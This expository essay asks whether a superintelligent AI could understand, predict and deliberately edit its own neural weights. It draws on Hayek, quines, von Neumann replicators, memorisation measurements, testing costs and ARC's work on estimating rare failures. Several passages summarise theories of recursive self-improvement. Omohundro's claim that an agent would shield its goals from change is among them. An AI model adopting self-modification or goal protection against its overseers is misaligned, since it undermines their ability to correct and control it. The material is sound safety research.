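# Whether a superintelligent system could fully understand and predict its own neural weights

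## What it would mean for a system to understand its own weights

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large collection of numbers, called its weights. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the program performs well. The language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are neural networks, and the large ones have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but nobody can tell from the numbers alone everything the network will do, or what it would do if some of them were different. A superintelligent AI built this way would start with the same limited understanding of its own weights. If it came to understand them fully, it could redesign itself deliberately. Otherwise it would have to experiment on copies of itself or go back to the automatic procedure that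 produced it.

### Weights, activations and training

The smallest useful example is one artificial neuron with two inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give a total of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. Inputs of 2 and 3 give a total of 1 − 3 = −2, so the output is 0.

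Even in a network of one neuron, the effect of changing a weight depends on the input. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 1 increases the output from 0.5 to 2 on the inputs 3 and 1, but leaves it at 0 on the inputs 2 and 3. This is a weight edit, meaning any direct change to the weights, from a single value to a pattern spread over many layers.

A network stacks such neurons in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* from the layer before and computes *h = f(Wx + b)*. Here *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of added constants (which count as weights too), and *f* is a simple rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The results *h* are the layer's activations, temporary numbers that change with the input. One run from input to output is a forward pass. In a language model, a forward pass turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.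 The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A long answer takes thousands of forward passes, all with the same weights.

Training is the procedure that sets the weights. It starts from random numbers. The training program runs the network on an example and scores how wrong the output is as a single number, the loss *L*. It then computes the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight, each giving how fast *L* would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small step against its slope:

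*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. Then it does the same again with more examples, an enormous number of times. People write the training program, choose the layers and collect the data. Nobody writes the weights, and training leaves no notes on what any of them is for.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, cites a similar complaint from 1999, which described neural networks as black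 boxes whose intelligence sits in numeric weights and connections.

Training can compensate for faults in the surrounding code so well that programmers miss them. In the discussion under a 2021 forum post, *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, one participant described spending days on a network with disappointing accuracy. The cause was a bug in a matrix multiplication routine. The participant had suspected the model and the mathematics instead, because they had not thought training could find weights that worked around broken arithmetic.

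### Four grades of self-knowledge

"Understanding one's own weights" can mean several things, and arguments about it go wrong when people slide between them. Write *F(θ, x)* for the output of a network with weights *θ* on input *x*. Four grades of knowledge are worth separating:

1. Possession: the system has *θ* on file and can look up any number in it.
2. Execution: the system can run the network, and so can find *F(θ, x)* for any *x* it cares to try.
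3. Explanation: the system has a shorter account of the network that correctly gives *F(θ, x)*, or some property of it, for every *x* in a stated class, without running the network. "It adds any two three-digit numbers correctly" would be a modest example.
4. Foresight: given an edit *δ*, the system can tell what *F(θ + δ, x)* will be on a stated class of inputs without running the edited network.

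A cake recipe shows how each can exist without the next. The quantities on the recipe card stand for the weights, and the tin and oven stand for the input. A cook may have the card but no oven. With an oven, the cook can bake the cake, but may have no way to find out how it would turn out in a deeper tin except by baking it in one. After some years the cook has a rule for how many minutes to add per centimetre of depth, and it works for every tin in the kitchen. But the cook can't use that rule to work out what halving the sugar would do, because sugar browns the crust and keeps the crumb moist as well as sweetening the cake.

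A system may not even be able to read its own weights. A chatbot uses its weights in every forward pass, but they are not in its input, much as people cannot see their own synapses. To read its weights, the system needs access to the file that stores them and a program that can open it.

Each grade can be met partially, and their order is not strict. For example, anyone can predict that setting every weight to zero will ruin a network, even without being able to explain how the network works. The difficult edits are those meant to improve one ability without changing anything else.

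Instead of predicting what an edit to its weights will do, a system can test the edit by copying the network, changing the copy and running it. This requires only access to the weights and the means to run the copy. Simulating the edited network "in its head" would also be a test, because the simulation has to carry out the same forward passes. Testing doesn't directly show how the network will behave on untested inputs, and a self-improving agent will meet many of them.

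Any of these kinds of knowledge can be part of a self-model, which is whatever a system holds or can compute that describes its own workings. An AI could have a detailed self-model that explains its habits well and still not know which weights to change to alter one of them.

### From source code to weights

The worry about self-knowledge comes from writing that predates modern networks. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI" for a system built to start such a process. *Seed AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by prhodes, Swimmer963 and colleagues, defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Such a system might begin with very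 little intelligence and reach or pass the human level over many rounds.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives a reason to expect this behaviour from systems that nobody designed for it. It argues that an agent that works better can reach almost any goal more easily, and that an improvement helps the agent throughout its future, so goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency.

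In the *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* that same autumn, Omohundro (2007) said a self-improving system would need formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and its hardware. It would also watch its own execution, learn from it, and reason about possible changes to itself before making them. Such a system would have all four grades described above. Omohundro said that none existed yet, though at least five groups were working on one.

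Readable source code does not guarantee understanding either, as an example from the lecture shows. Omohundro had helped develop a programming language for parallel computers. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined about 30 lines of its supporting code over about six months before one of them noticed that a rare sequence of events would make it fail. Still, the code had an author and a purpose that a reader could check it against.

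Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, removed most of that help. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of an AI that reads research papers, discusses ideas with human researchers and rewrites its own code. The post argues that in a deep learning system, the network has taken over the role of the source code. An AI could certainly rewrite the ordinary code that trains and runs the network, but most of the system's knowledge and abilities are in the weights.

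This matters for repairs. A programmer who wants a faster memory lookup can find the lookup function, read what it is for and replace it, but a network has no labelled lookup function. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers first examined language models, they could make sense of some individual neurons, but the great majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. An agent that changed a few thousand weights to improve its memory could not assume that its arithmetic didn't also depend on them.

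The system also could not assume that those weights had no effect on its goals. Omohundro's agent has an explicit utility function, a formula that scores possible futures. It will normally protect that formula from change because it judges every action by its present goals, including the action of changing them, and a future self with different goals would serve the present ones less well. Because the formula is separate, the agent can at least tell which part to leave alone. In a trained network, whatever serves as its goals is stored somewhere among the same numbers as everything else. An agent built this way that wants to improve itself without damaging its abilities or goals has to know what an edit does, or else use a method that avoids the need to know, such as rewriting parts of the network as readable code.

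### What "superintelligent" and "fully" mean

A superintelligent system far outperforms the best human experts at practically every intellectual task, including AI research. Because this definition only compares the system with people, it doesn't settle whether the system could understand its own network, which is harder to study than today's networks and grows along with the system.

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, treats understanding as compression for a purpose, in which a smaller description keeps the answers to some class of questions and discards the rest. A subway map, for example, shows how to get from Brooklyn to Queens but not where the hills are. On this view, understanding is always relative to certain questions. That seems right for neural networks too, so the word "fully" needs care when asking whether a system could fully understand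 its own weights.

On the most demanding reading of "fully", the system knows every output on every input, for its present weights and for any edited version. No list could hold all these outputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^4,699 different prompts of just 1,000 fragments. A system that can only run its network can still find any single output on the list. But it lacks statements about the whole list, such as "no prompt will ever make me do this", and statements about versions of itself that it has not run.

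The modest reading covers only the questions that matter to the agent, such as whether an edit will make it better at mathematics, and whether it will still write working code and want the same things afterwards. These questions are few, but each covers a vast number of situations. Omohundro's agent would not seek complete answers even to these. It would treat how long to think about itself as an economic decision, and act once acting had a higher expected value than further thought.

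The difference between the two readings depends on whether a short explanation exists. *The Structure of Opacity* uses chess to show that the consequences of rules can be hard to work out even when nothing is hidden. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network of 270 million weights on the judgements of a leading chess program, Stockfish 16. Without looking ahead, the network reached a rating near 2900 in online blitz, which is grandmaster level, but it still fell short of Stockfish. The essay takes this as a sign that no compact formula can replace the search through possible moves. One network in one game is weak evidence for that, and the essay acknowledges that a perfect evaluator exists in principle because chess is finite. The warning still applies to a superintelligence, which would find the shortcuts that exist in its own weights but might not know in advance which of its questions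 have one.

In one respect, a network is far easier to predict than most things scientists study. The same essay repeats a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, in which the gravity of people standing near a billiard table makes even ideal balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions. Unmeasured disturbances like this do not affect a network. Its weights are known exactly, and apart from small rounding differences between machines, the same input gives the same activations every time. Any difficulty in predicting it must therefore come from the amount of computation and the structure of the questions.

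One reason to doubt that a system could fully understand itself is that it must fit any description of itself into its own limited memory, and a complete description would seem to need a description of that description as well. Testing edits to a network as large as its own would also take about as much computing power as running itself repeatedly. Self-reference poses a logical difficulty too, because a system that learns a prediction of its own behaviour may behave differently as a result.

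On the other side, interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, has advanced quickly enough that Amodei bets on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within five to ten years. A digital system can also copy itself as many times as its hardware allows and try each change on a copy first. And it can read every weight and activation in its own network exactly, which no neuroscientist has been able to do with a brain.

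## Whether a system can hold a complete description of itself

### The argument from size

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a mind is not complex enough to explain itself. In his theory, a brain explains something by building a model of it, and it builds models by sorting things into classes. He argued that anything that sorts must be more complex than the things it sorts. For example, a machine that sorts rods by length needs a different response for each possible length, although each rod has only one length.

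Hayek supported this with a counting argument. Suppose objects can differ in *n* yes-or-no respects. A sorter that responds differently to every combination needs at least 2^*n* responses, so ten respects require 1,024. Hayek measured the complexity of the objects by *n* and that of the sorter by the much larger number of responses. He concluded that no agent can explain objects as complex as itself, so the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. A more complex brain might explain ours, but not itself. He also argued that a complete picture of the world would have to include the mind that holds the picture, and therefore a picture of the picture, and so on without end.

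Lewis (2017), in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, traces the argument to a 1943 essay in which Hayek opposed psychologists and philosophers who wanted to replace all talk of ideas and purposes with physical descriptions. Hayek sometimes cited Gödel's theorems, which concern the limits of mathematical proof, when discussing the argument. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, finds only an analogy between the theorems and Hayek's claim, so the claim has to rest on the counting and regress arguments.

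The same worry comes up about neural networks. The forum post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* describes a hypothetical AI that works out the algorithms inside its own network, rewrites them as ordinary code and improves the code. One commenter doubted that a network could do this to itself, citing superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, so that the features overlap. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a concept. If the hypothesis is right, the commenter argued, a large network acts like an even larger one squeezed into fewer neurons, so only a larger network could read it, and reading that larger network would take a still larger one. A reply cited circuits, parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, as a sign that one can read a network piece by piece.

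Hayek's count is flawed because it measures the sorter and the objects differently. A sorter with ten yes-or-no detectors has 1,024 possible responses but only ten detectors, and a description of it need not be much longer than a description of the objects. If Hayek had scored the sorter the way he scored the objects, most of the gap between them would have disappeared.

He also left out external memory. One of his examples is a calculating machine that shows at most nine digits. It cannot show how many different calculations it can perform, because that number has more than nine digits. For the sum 999,999,999 alone, there are 500 million different pairs of numbers it could add. But someone with the same machine and a sheet of paper could work out the number in parts and write down the digits that don't fit on the display.

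Alan Turing proved a far more general result of this kind in the 1930s, which the mathematician John von Neumann explained in his essay *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Turing's universal automaton is a fixed machine that reads a description of any other automaton from a paper tape and then behaves like that automaton. It can do this even if the other automaton is twice its size and complexity, because the extra complexity is on the tape. An agent can therefore work out what a more complex object would do, given a description of the object, enough external memory and enough time.

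A narrower version of the size argument is sound. A memory of *N* bits has 2^*N* possible states. Any smaller part of it, with *M* bits, has only 2^*M*, so the part cannot have a different state for every state of the whole. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proves more generally that, in both classical and quantum physics, an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer.

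That limit applies to the system's whole present state, including the contents of the memory it uses to observe itself. Weights are easier to describe because they stay the same while the network runs, so a copy on disk remains accurate however long the system takes to read it.

### Programs that contain their own text

Hayek's regress would still be a problem if a complete description had to contain a description of itself. Programmers have a standard way round this, called a quine: a program that takes no input and prints its own complete text. The idea works in English too:

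> Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with exactly that sentence. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give a version in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name *s*. In the template, %r marks a gap, \n a line break and %% a percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the same two lines. This avoids the regress because the template has a gap in place of a copy of itself.

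In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can do far more with its own text than print it. Let *G* be any procedure that takes the text of a program together with an input *x*. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a program *p* that, given *x*, does exactly what *G* would do with *p*'s own text and *x*. The construction takes four steps:

1. For any program text *a*, let *s(a)* be the text of a program that, given *x*, runs *a* on the pair *(a, x)*. Producing *s(a)* only requires pasting *a* into a fixed template.
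2. Write a program *q* that, given a pair *(a, x)*, computes *s(a)* and then runs *G* on *(s(a), x)*.
3. Let *p* be *s(q)*.
4. Given *x*, *p* runs *q* on *(q, x)*. By step 2, *q* then computes *s(q)*, which is *p*, and runs *G* on *(p, x)*.

If *G* counts the letters in a text, *p* counts its own letters. If *G* looks for a certain kind of programming error, *p* looks for that error in itself. *p* need not be much longer than *G*, so self-inspection does not require an endless series of larger programs. However, a program can do with its own text only what another program could do with the same text.

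Von Neumann solved the corresponding problem for machines that build machines. Organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex. Yet the version of the size argument he began with implies that complexity should fall with every generation, because an automaton that builds another would seem to need a complete description of it plus the machinery to carry the description out.

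His design has three parts. *A* is a constructor that builds whatever automaton a description specifies. *B* is a copier that duplicates any description. *C* is a controller that has *A* build the new automaton and *B* copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new automaton. The three parts together are called *D*, and *I_D* is a description of *D*. When *D* is given *I_D*, it builds a second *D* and puts a copy of *I_D* inside it, so the new machine is identical to the one that made it.

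The description covers only *D*. It doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Von Neumann pointed out that this is not circular, since *D* is complete before anyone writes *I_D*, and adding *I_D* does not change it. Living cells treat DNA in both ways, translating it into proteins and duplicating it. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* notes that von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

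Von Neumann also considered changes to the description. Suppose it specifies *D* plus an extra device *F*, so that the machine reproduces itself and also builds *F*. Changing the *F* part leaves a machine that still reproduces but builds something else, whereas arbitrary changes are usually fatal. A machine with a complete description of itself can therefore produce an altered successor, but the description doesn't indicate which changes are safe.

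An AI that runs on a neural network already fits this scheme. The weight file and program code are the description, and an ordinary copy command is the copier. Copying the weights perfectly does not require the network to interpret them.

### A network that outputs its own weights

Copying a file doesn't use the network, though. A stricter requirement is that the network itself output its weights. The regress looks worse here than it did for programs, because a final layer with *A* inputs and *B* outputs has *A × B* weights, which is more than *B* whenever *A* is greater than one. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) describes the same obstacle: every output neuron that produces a weight adds at least one more weight to the network.

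Chang and Lipson avoided this by having their network output one weight at a time. The network takes a weight's position as input and outputs its prediction of that weight's value. It has 20,100 weights, so a full self-description takes 20,100 forward passes.

The researchers could not enter a weight's position as an ordinary number, because a network's output cannot change arbitrarily fast as its input changes, and neighbouring weights can be very different. They instead used a list of 20,100 entries, all zero except for a 1 at the position in question. Connecting a list that long to 100 neurons takes about two million more weights, which would bring back the original problem, so they fixed those weights at random values and did not require the network to reproduce them. A few lines of code could regenerate them from a short starting value, but the network itself tries to output only about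 one per cent of the numbers it runs on.

The match was approximate even for that one per cent. Chang and Lipson measured the error by adding up the squared differences between the network's true weights and its predictions of them. The total was 90.16 before training. Ordinary training reduced it to 32.10, which corresponds to an average error of 0.040 per weight. They then tried a method they call regeneration, which replaces all the weights with the network's own predictions, trains the network for one round and repeats. After ten repetitions, the total was 0.86 and the average error was 0.0065 per weight.

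Regeneration has a trivial solution, which is a network whose weights are all zero. Such a network always outputs zero, so it describes itself perfectly but does nothing else. The researchers' network rapidly collapsed to this solution when they left out the training rounds, but when they included them, its weights stayed about as large as those of a normal network.

They also trained a slightly larger version to recognise handwritten digits while reproducing its weights. It classified 90.41% of the test images correctly, against 96.33% for an identical network trained only on the digits, so it made about two and a half times as many mistakes. Training favoured the digits, and the error in the reproduced weights grew. When training continued, it eventually served only digit recognition.

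This was one small experiment from 2018, and a better design might do much better. Still, it illustrates a real constraint, because a network that has to output its own weights must satisfy one condition for each weight, which could leave little freedom to do anything useful. A system that can open its weight file avoids this constraint.

### How much room a self-copy takes

Suppose a superintelligent system has a trillion weights of 16 bits each. A full copy of them takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Reading that copy as text is less practical. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the number of tokens they can take in at once is limited by their context window. If each weight takes three tokens to write out, the copy is three trillion tokens long, which would fill three million context windows of a million tokens each.

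Whether the network could memorise the file instead depends on how much arbitrary data it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity for language models in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small networks on random strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Because the strings have no pattern, a network can only learn them by memorising them. The researchers then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings with the trained network's help. The number of bits saved is the amount the network has memorised.

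As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One network with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. At that rate, a network could memorise only about 22% of an incompressible copy of its own weights at 16 bits each, even if it memorised nothing else.

The percentage is rough. Morris and colleagues call their result a lower bound because training may not find the best possible weights. The networks they tested had at most 20 million weights, and one with a trillion would be at least 50,000 times as large. The result also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar test with random labels, which is also a lower bound.

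The system may also not need an exact copy. Morris and colleagues note that other researchers have compressed language models to fewer than 2 bits per weight while keeping much of their usefulness. In Morris and colleagues' own experiments, training in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added bits stored nothing.

| For a network of a trillion weights | Gigabytes |
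|---|---|
| Exact copy at 16 bits per weight | 2,000 |
| Rough copy at 2 bits per weight | 250 |
| Memorised data at 3.6 bits per weight (Morris and colleagues) | 450 |
| Memorised data at 0.8 bits per weight (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 100 |

On the more generous measurement, a network would have room for a rough copy of itself. But the copy would take up more than half of the network's capacity, and learning it would change the weights the network was trying to learn. A rough copy would also be a poor guide to small edits, because rounding the weights could hide them.

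The bound applies only to data unrelated to the network, so it does not rule out quines. Storing random strings takes up capacity because they are new information, whereas a program already consists of its own text. In the Python example, the template describes the rest of the program, and the program describes the template by copying it. For the same reason, counting bits does not rule out a neural network that outputs all its weights exactly, and the all-zero network does this. The bound does apply to a network that has a useful job and must also memorise a separate file as large as itself.

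### Storing, consulting and grasping

The size argument fails if "holding a description of oneself" means storing one. A system with 2 terabytes to spare can store a copy of its weights, and if the description must also cover the spare disk, it only needs a line saying that the disk contains a second copy of the same file. The argument seems strong largely because "holding a description" can mean several things.

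The system can also read the description piece by piece. A window of a million tokens holds about 333,000 weights at a time, and many questions need far fewer. To compute a layer's output, the system can fetch the weights one at a time and keep a running total. It has to store the activations it still needs, but never the whole table of weights. Repeating this for every layer gives the exact output of a network much too large to fit in the window, but the process is slow and covers only one input.

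Other questions are harder to divide into parts. The side effects of an edit may depend on thousands of weights in different layers that matter only in combination. The system can take notes as it reads, but it has to decide what to write down before it knows which combinations matter. The forum commenter's point about needing to interpret the whole applies here. But the system needs more working memory rather than a larger network, and it can get that memory without adding weights.

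Three million copies of the system, each with a million-token window, could together hold the entire weight file. Adding copies would increase the total working memory without adding anything to describe, because the same weight file describes every copy. Interpretability researchers already use a copy of a network to read that network on a small scale, in natural language autoencoders. However, no single copy of the system would have all the weights in its window. The copies would have to send each other summaries, and any summary much shorter than the file might omit something that matters.

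The size argument rules out grasping every weight at once, at least for a single copy with a window like this one. This limit comes from particular hardware and designs, not from logic, so a system with a vastly larger window could have the whole file in view. It still might not understand the weights, because a short explanation of them might not exist.

Von Neumann suspected that some things have no complete description shorter than themselves. His example was recognising a triangle. One can describe in words how to recognise triangles with straight sides, but the description keeps growing as one adds triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their sides and triangles that are only shaded areas. Triangles are a tiny part of what people see as alike. For visual likeness in general, he thought the simplest complete description might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. If parts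 of a trained network are like that, a system of any size could store, consult and run them, but could not replace them with anything shorter.

Hayek's claim holds only in part if a system can use external memory and copies of itself, and he anticipated much of the reason. He accepted that people who understood the principle of the brain might build a machine that fully reproduced its action and predicted what it would do. He saw no contradiction in this, just as he saw none in people designing a calculating machine whose answers they cannot foresee. A machine that reproduces a human brain is still hypothetical. A digital system can reproduce its own network by copying a file, so Hayek's argument gives no reason to doubt that it could find out what the network does in a given case.

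Hayek also distinguished explaining the principle of a thing from explaining it in detail. Someone can know how clockwork turns a pair of hands without being able to say where the hands of a particular clock will be. He called this a difference of degree and thought people could usually get from principle to detail by making the model more complex. He made an exception for the mind because he assumed the model had to fit inside the same brain. A system that can keep the model on a disk has more room to refine it.

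The system still cannot hold a complete record of its own current state. It could pause a copy of itself and examine every weight and activation in the copy, but doing so would change its own activations, so the record would already be out of date. This hardly matters for most weight edits, because reading the weights on disk does not change them.

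## What it costs to run and test a network one's own size

A system that has no short explanation of its weights can still run them and observe the output. A dense network uses every weight for every token, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass through a dense network with a trillion weights therefore takes about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. This leaves out the operations for comparing tokens with one another, which increase with the length of the text but are usually the smaller part.

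A test of a billion tokens, such as a million tasks of 1,000 tokens each, takes 2 × 10^21 operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations per second, would do 10^20 operations per second in total and finish the test in 20 seconds. Training the same network on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or about two weeks in the same data centre.

Running an edited copy takes as much compute as running the original, because an edit changes the values of the weights, not their number. With the compute used for one training run, the system could put 60,000 edited copies through the billion-token test. Testing a copy therefore takes little compute compared with training, but the system can't skip any of the copy's computation.

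### Testing every weight

Suppose the system measures what each weight contributes by deleting it, repeating the billion-token test, and putting it back before moving on to the next. A trillion tests would take 2 × 10^33 operations, as many as 17 million training runs. The imaginary data centre would need more than 600,000 years to finish them.

Weights also work in combination. There are about 5 × 10^23 pairs, and testing the network with each pair deleted in turn would take about 10^45 operations. At a trillionth of a joule per operation, roughly what current chips use, that would require as much energy as the Sun gives off in a month. Testing every set of three would require more than the Sun will give off in its lifetime.

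Instead of working through such a list, the system could delete weights in blocks of a million and look closely only at the blocks that matter. This cuts the first round to a million tests, which take as much compute as 17 training runs. But two blocks may do the same job, in which case deleting either one alone changes nothing, and only deleting both reveals what they do. To find such backups by trial, the system has to test combinations again.

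### What a backward pass reveals

Training relies on a method that takes much less computation than testing weights one at a time. One forward pass followed by one backward pass produces the gradient for every weight.

The backward pass starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Let *s* be the slope of the loss with respect to a neuron's summed input. A weight *w* that carries an activation *a* into that neuron adds *w × a* to the sum, so the slope for the weight is *s × a*. Multiplying the slopes for this layer by its weights then gives the slopes for the layer before it. Each weight therefore requires two multiplications in the backward pass and one in the forward pass, so the two passes together take about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone.

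On the billion-token test, computing the full gradient takes 6 × 10^21 operations, about 300 billion times fewer than deleting the weights one by one. However, the gradient describes only the effects of very small changes to the present weights. The earlier neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 outputs zero on the inputs 2 and 3, and the slope of that output with respect to either weight is also zero. Yet raising the first weight by 2 brings the total from −2 to 2 and switches the neuron on. Only experiments can show how large an edit the gradient can predict.

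Recording how weights interact takes far more storage than recording their separate effects. Suppose a signal *x* passes through two weights, *a* and *b*, so that the output is *a × b × x*. If *a* and *b* are both 2 and *x* is 1, the output is 4. Doubling either weight adds 4, but doubling both adds 12, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate effects. To record how every pair of weights interacts, the system would need a table of second derivatives, which measure how the output's sensitivity to one weight changes as another weight changes. For a trillion weights, the table has 10^24 entries. Half of them are duplicates, but the rest would still take up about half a trillion times as much space as the weights.

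The system doesn't need the whole table to assess one proposed edit *δ*. If *g* is the gradient, the loss after a small edit is approximately

*L(w + δ)* ≈ *L(w)* + *g · δ* + ½ *δ · Hδ*

A standard method computes *Hδ* with a few times the compute of a forward pass, without constructing *H* itself. The system can therefore estimate the combined effect of the pairwise interactions in an edit *δ* it has already chosen. Listing the interactions between every pair of weights takes one such calculation per weight, or roughly 10^34 operations. That list would still cover only small changes and interactions between two weights at a time.

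### Failures too rare to see

An average over a billion tokens can hide a serious but very rare failure. If an edited copy fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*pn*). That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so a system that sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

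Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. At 1,000 tokens each, the trials take 6 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the training run, and occupy the data centre for about 17 hours. That is tolerable for one important edit, but testing a thousand candidate edits this way would take as much computation as 50 training runs. So would lowering the bound to one in a trillion for a single edit. Even one in a billion is not very strict, because a system that handles a billion conversations a day could meet that bound and still fail about once a day.

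The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. An opponent looking for failures won't choose inputs at random, and ordinary use can drift towards cases the test hardly covered.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output, using far fewer runs than brute force needs. They took three small language models, of one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or scraps of Python code ending in a colon. They picked tokens that a model ranks first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true frequencies by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, too few to expect the chosen token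 to rank first even once by chance.

The first approach, importance sampling, skews the inputs towards those that favour the target token and then corrects for the skew. If it makes an input 1,000 times as likely as normal, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The second approach records the network's final activations on random inputs and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the records. It then combines every first part with every second part, which produces about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones. The estimate is the share of artificial records that would produce the target token.

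Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the behaviour, and some triggers are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. We can estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the function as random, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible. A method that uses the network's internals could therefore estimate the probability of well-hidden failures that a search can't find.

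These are early results on tiny models. The "failure" was always a single token, whereas a dangerous action by an agent would unfold over thousands. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also point out a flaw in the scoring. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

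Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that accepts zeros and a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. An event with a chance of one in a million might consist of six steps, each with a chance of one in ten. At each stage, their method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies and varies them, and measures what share reaches the next level. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the older recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. The older method tends to overestimate, which is probably the safer mistake for a system checking an edit to itself, so it could win when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

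### Estimates without any runs

The Alignment Research Center's larger aim is to replace sampling with reasoning from the weights, and its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Seeing one happen would take about 10^18 samples, but measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

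Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made this work for one kind of network. (This is a different Wu.) An MLP is a plain stack of layers of neurons. Their algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs without a forward pass. It uses the weights and the known distribution of the inputs to work out the average and spread of each activation in the first layer, and how pairs of them vary together. More detailed versions also track groups of three or four. The algorithm then uses these statistics to work out the same ones for the next layer, and so on to the output.

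For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also tested rare events on the four-layer networks. Using about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes, they estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would do worse than guessing zero.

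The weights in these networks were random, however, so the networks did nothing useful. Training introduces structure that the algorithm doesn't take into account, and its guarantees don't carry over to trained networks. AIcrowd, which ran a $100,000 contest with ARC in 2026 to improve on these methods, calls trained networks "remarkably hard", and the contest used only random ones. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with a computing budget for each network equivalent to about 65,536 forward passes.

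For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects an estimator to need an explanation of the network's structure as a second input. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. That would matter less to a superintelligence, which needs only an algorithm that can use the explanation. Obtaining the explanation is a bigger difficulty. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, partly because it could in principle be impossible to find the structure efficiently from the finished weights. According to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. If the plan is right, a system trying to forecast its own rare failures may need a record of its training as well as its weights.

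Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a simple class of maths problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for such behaviour, but less than 50% likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network. If finding one is much harder, explanations could exist and still take too much computation for a system to find.

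### What interpretability tools have cost
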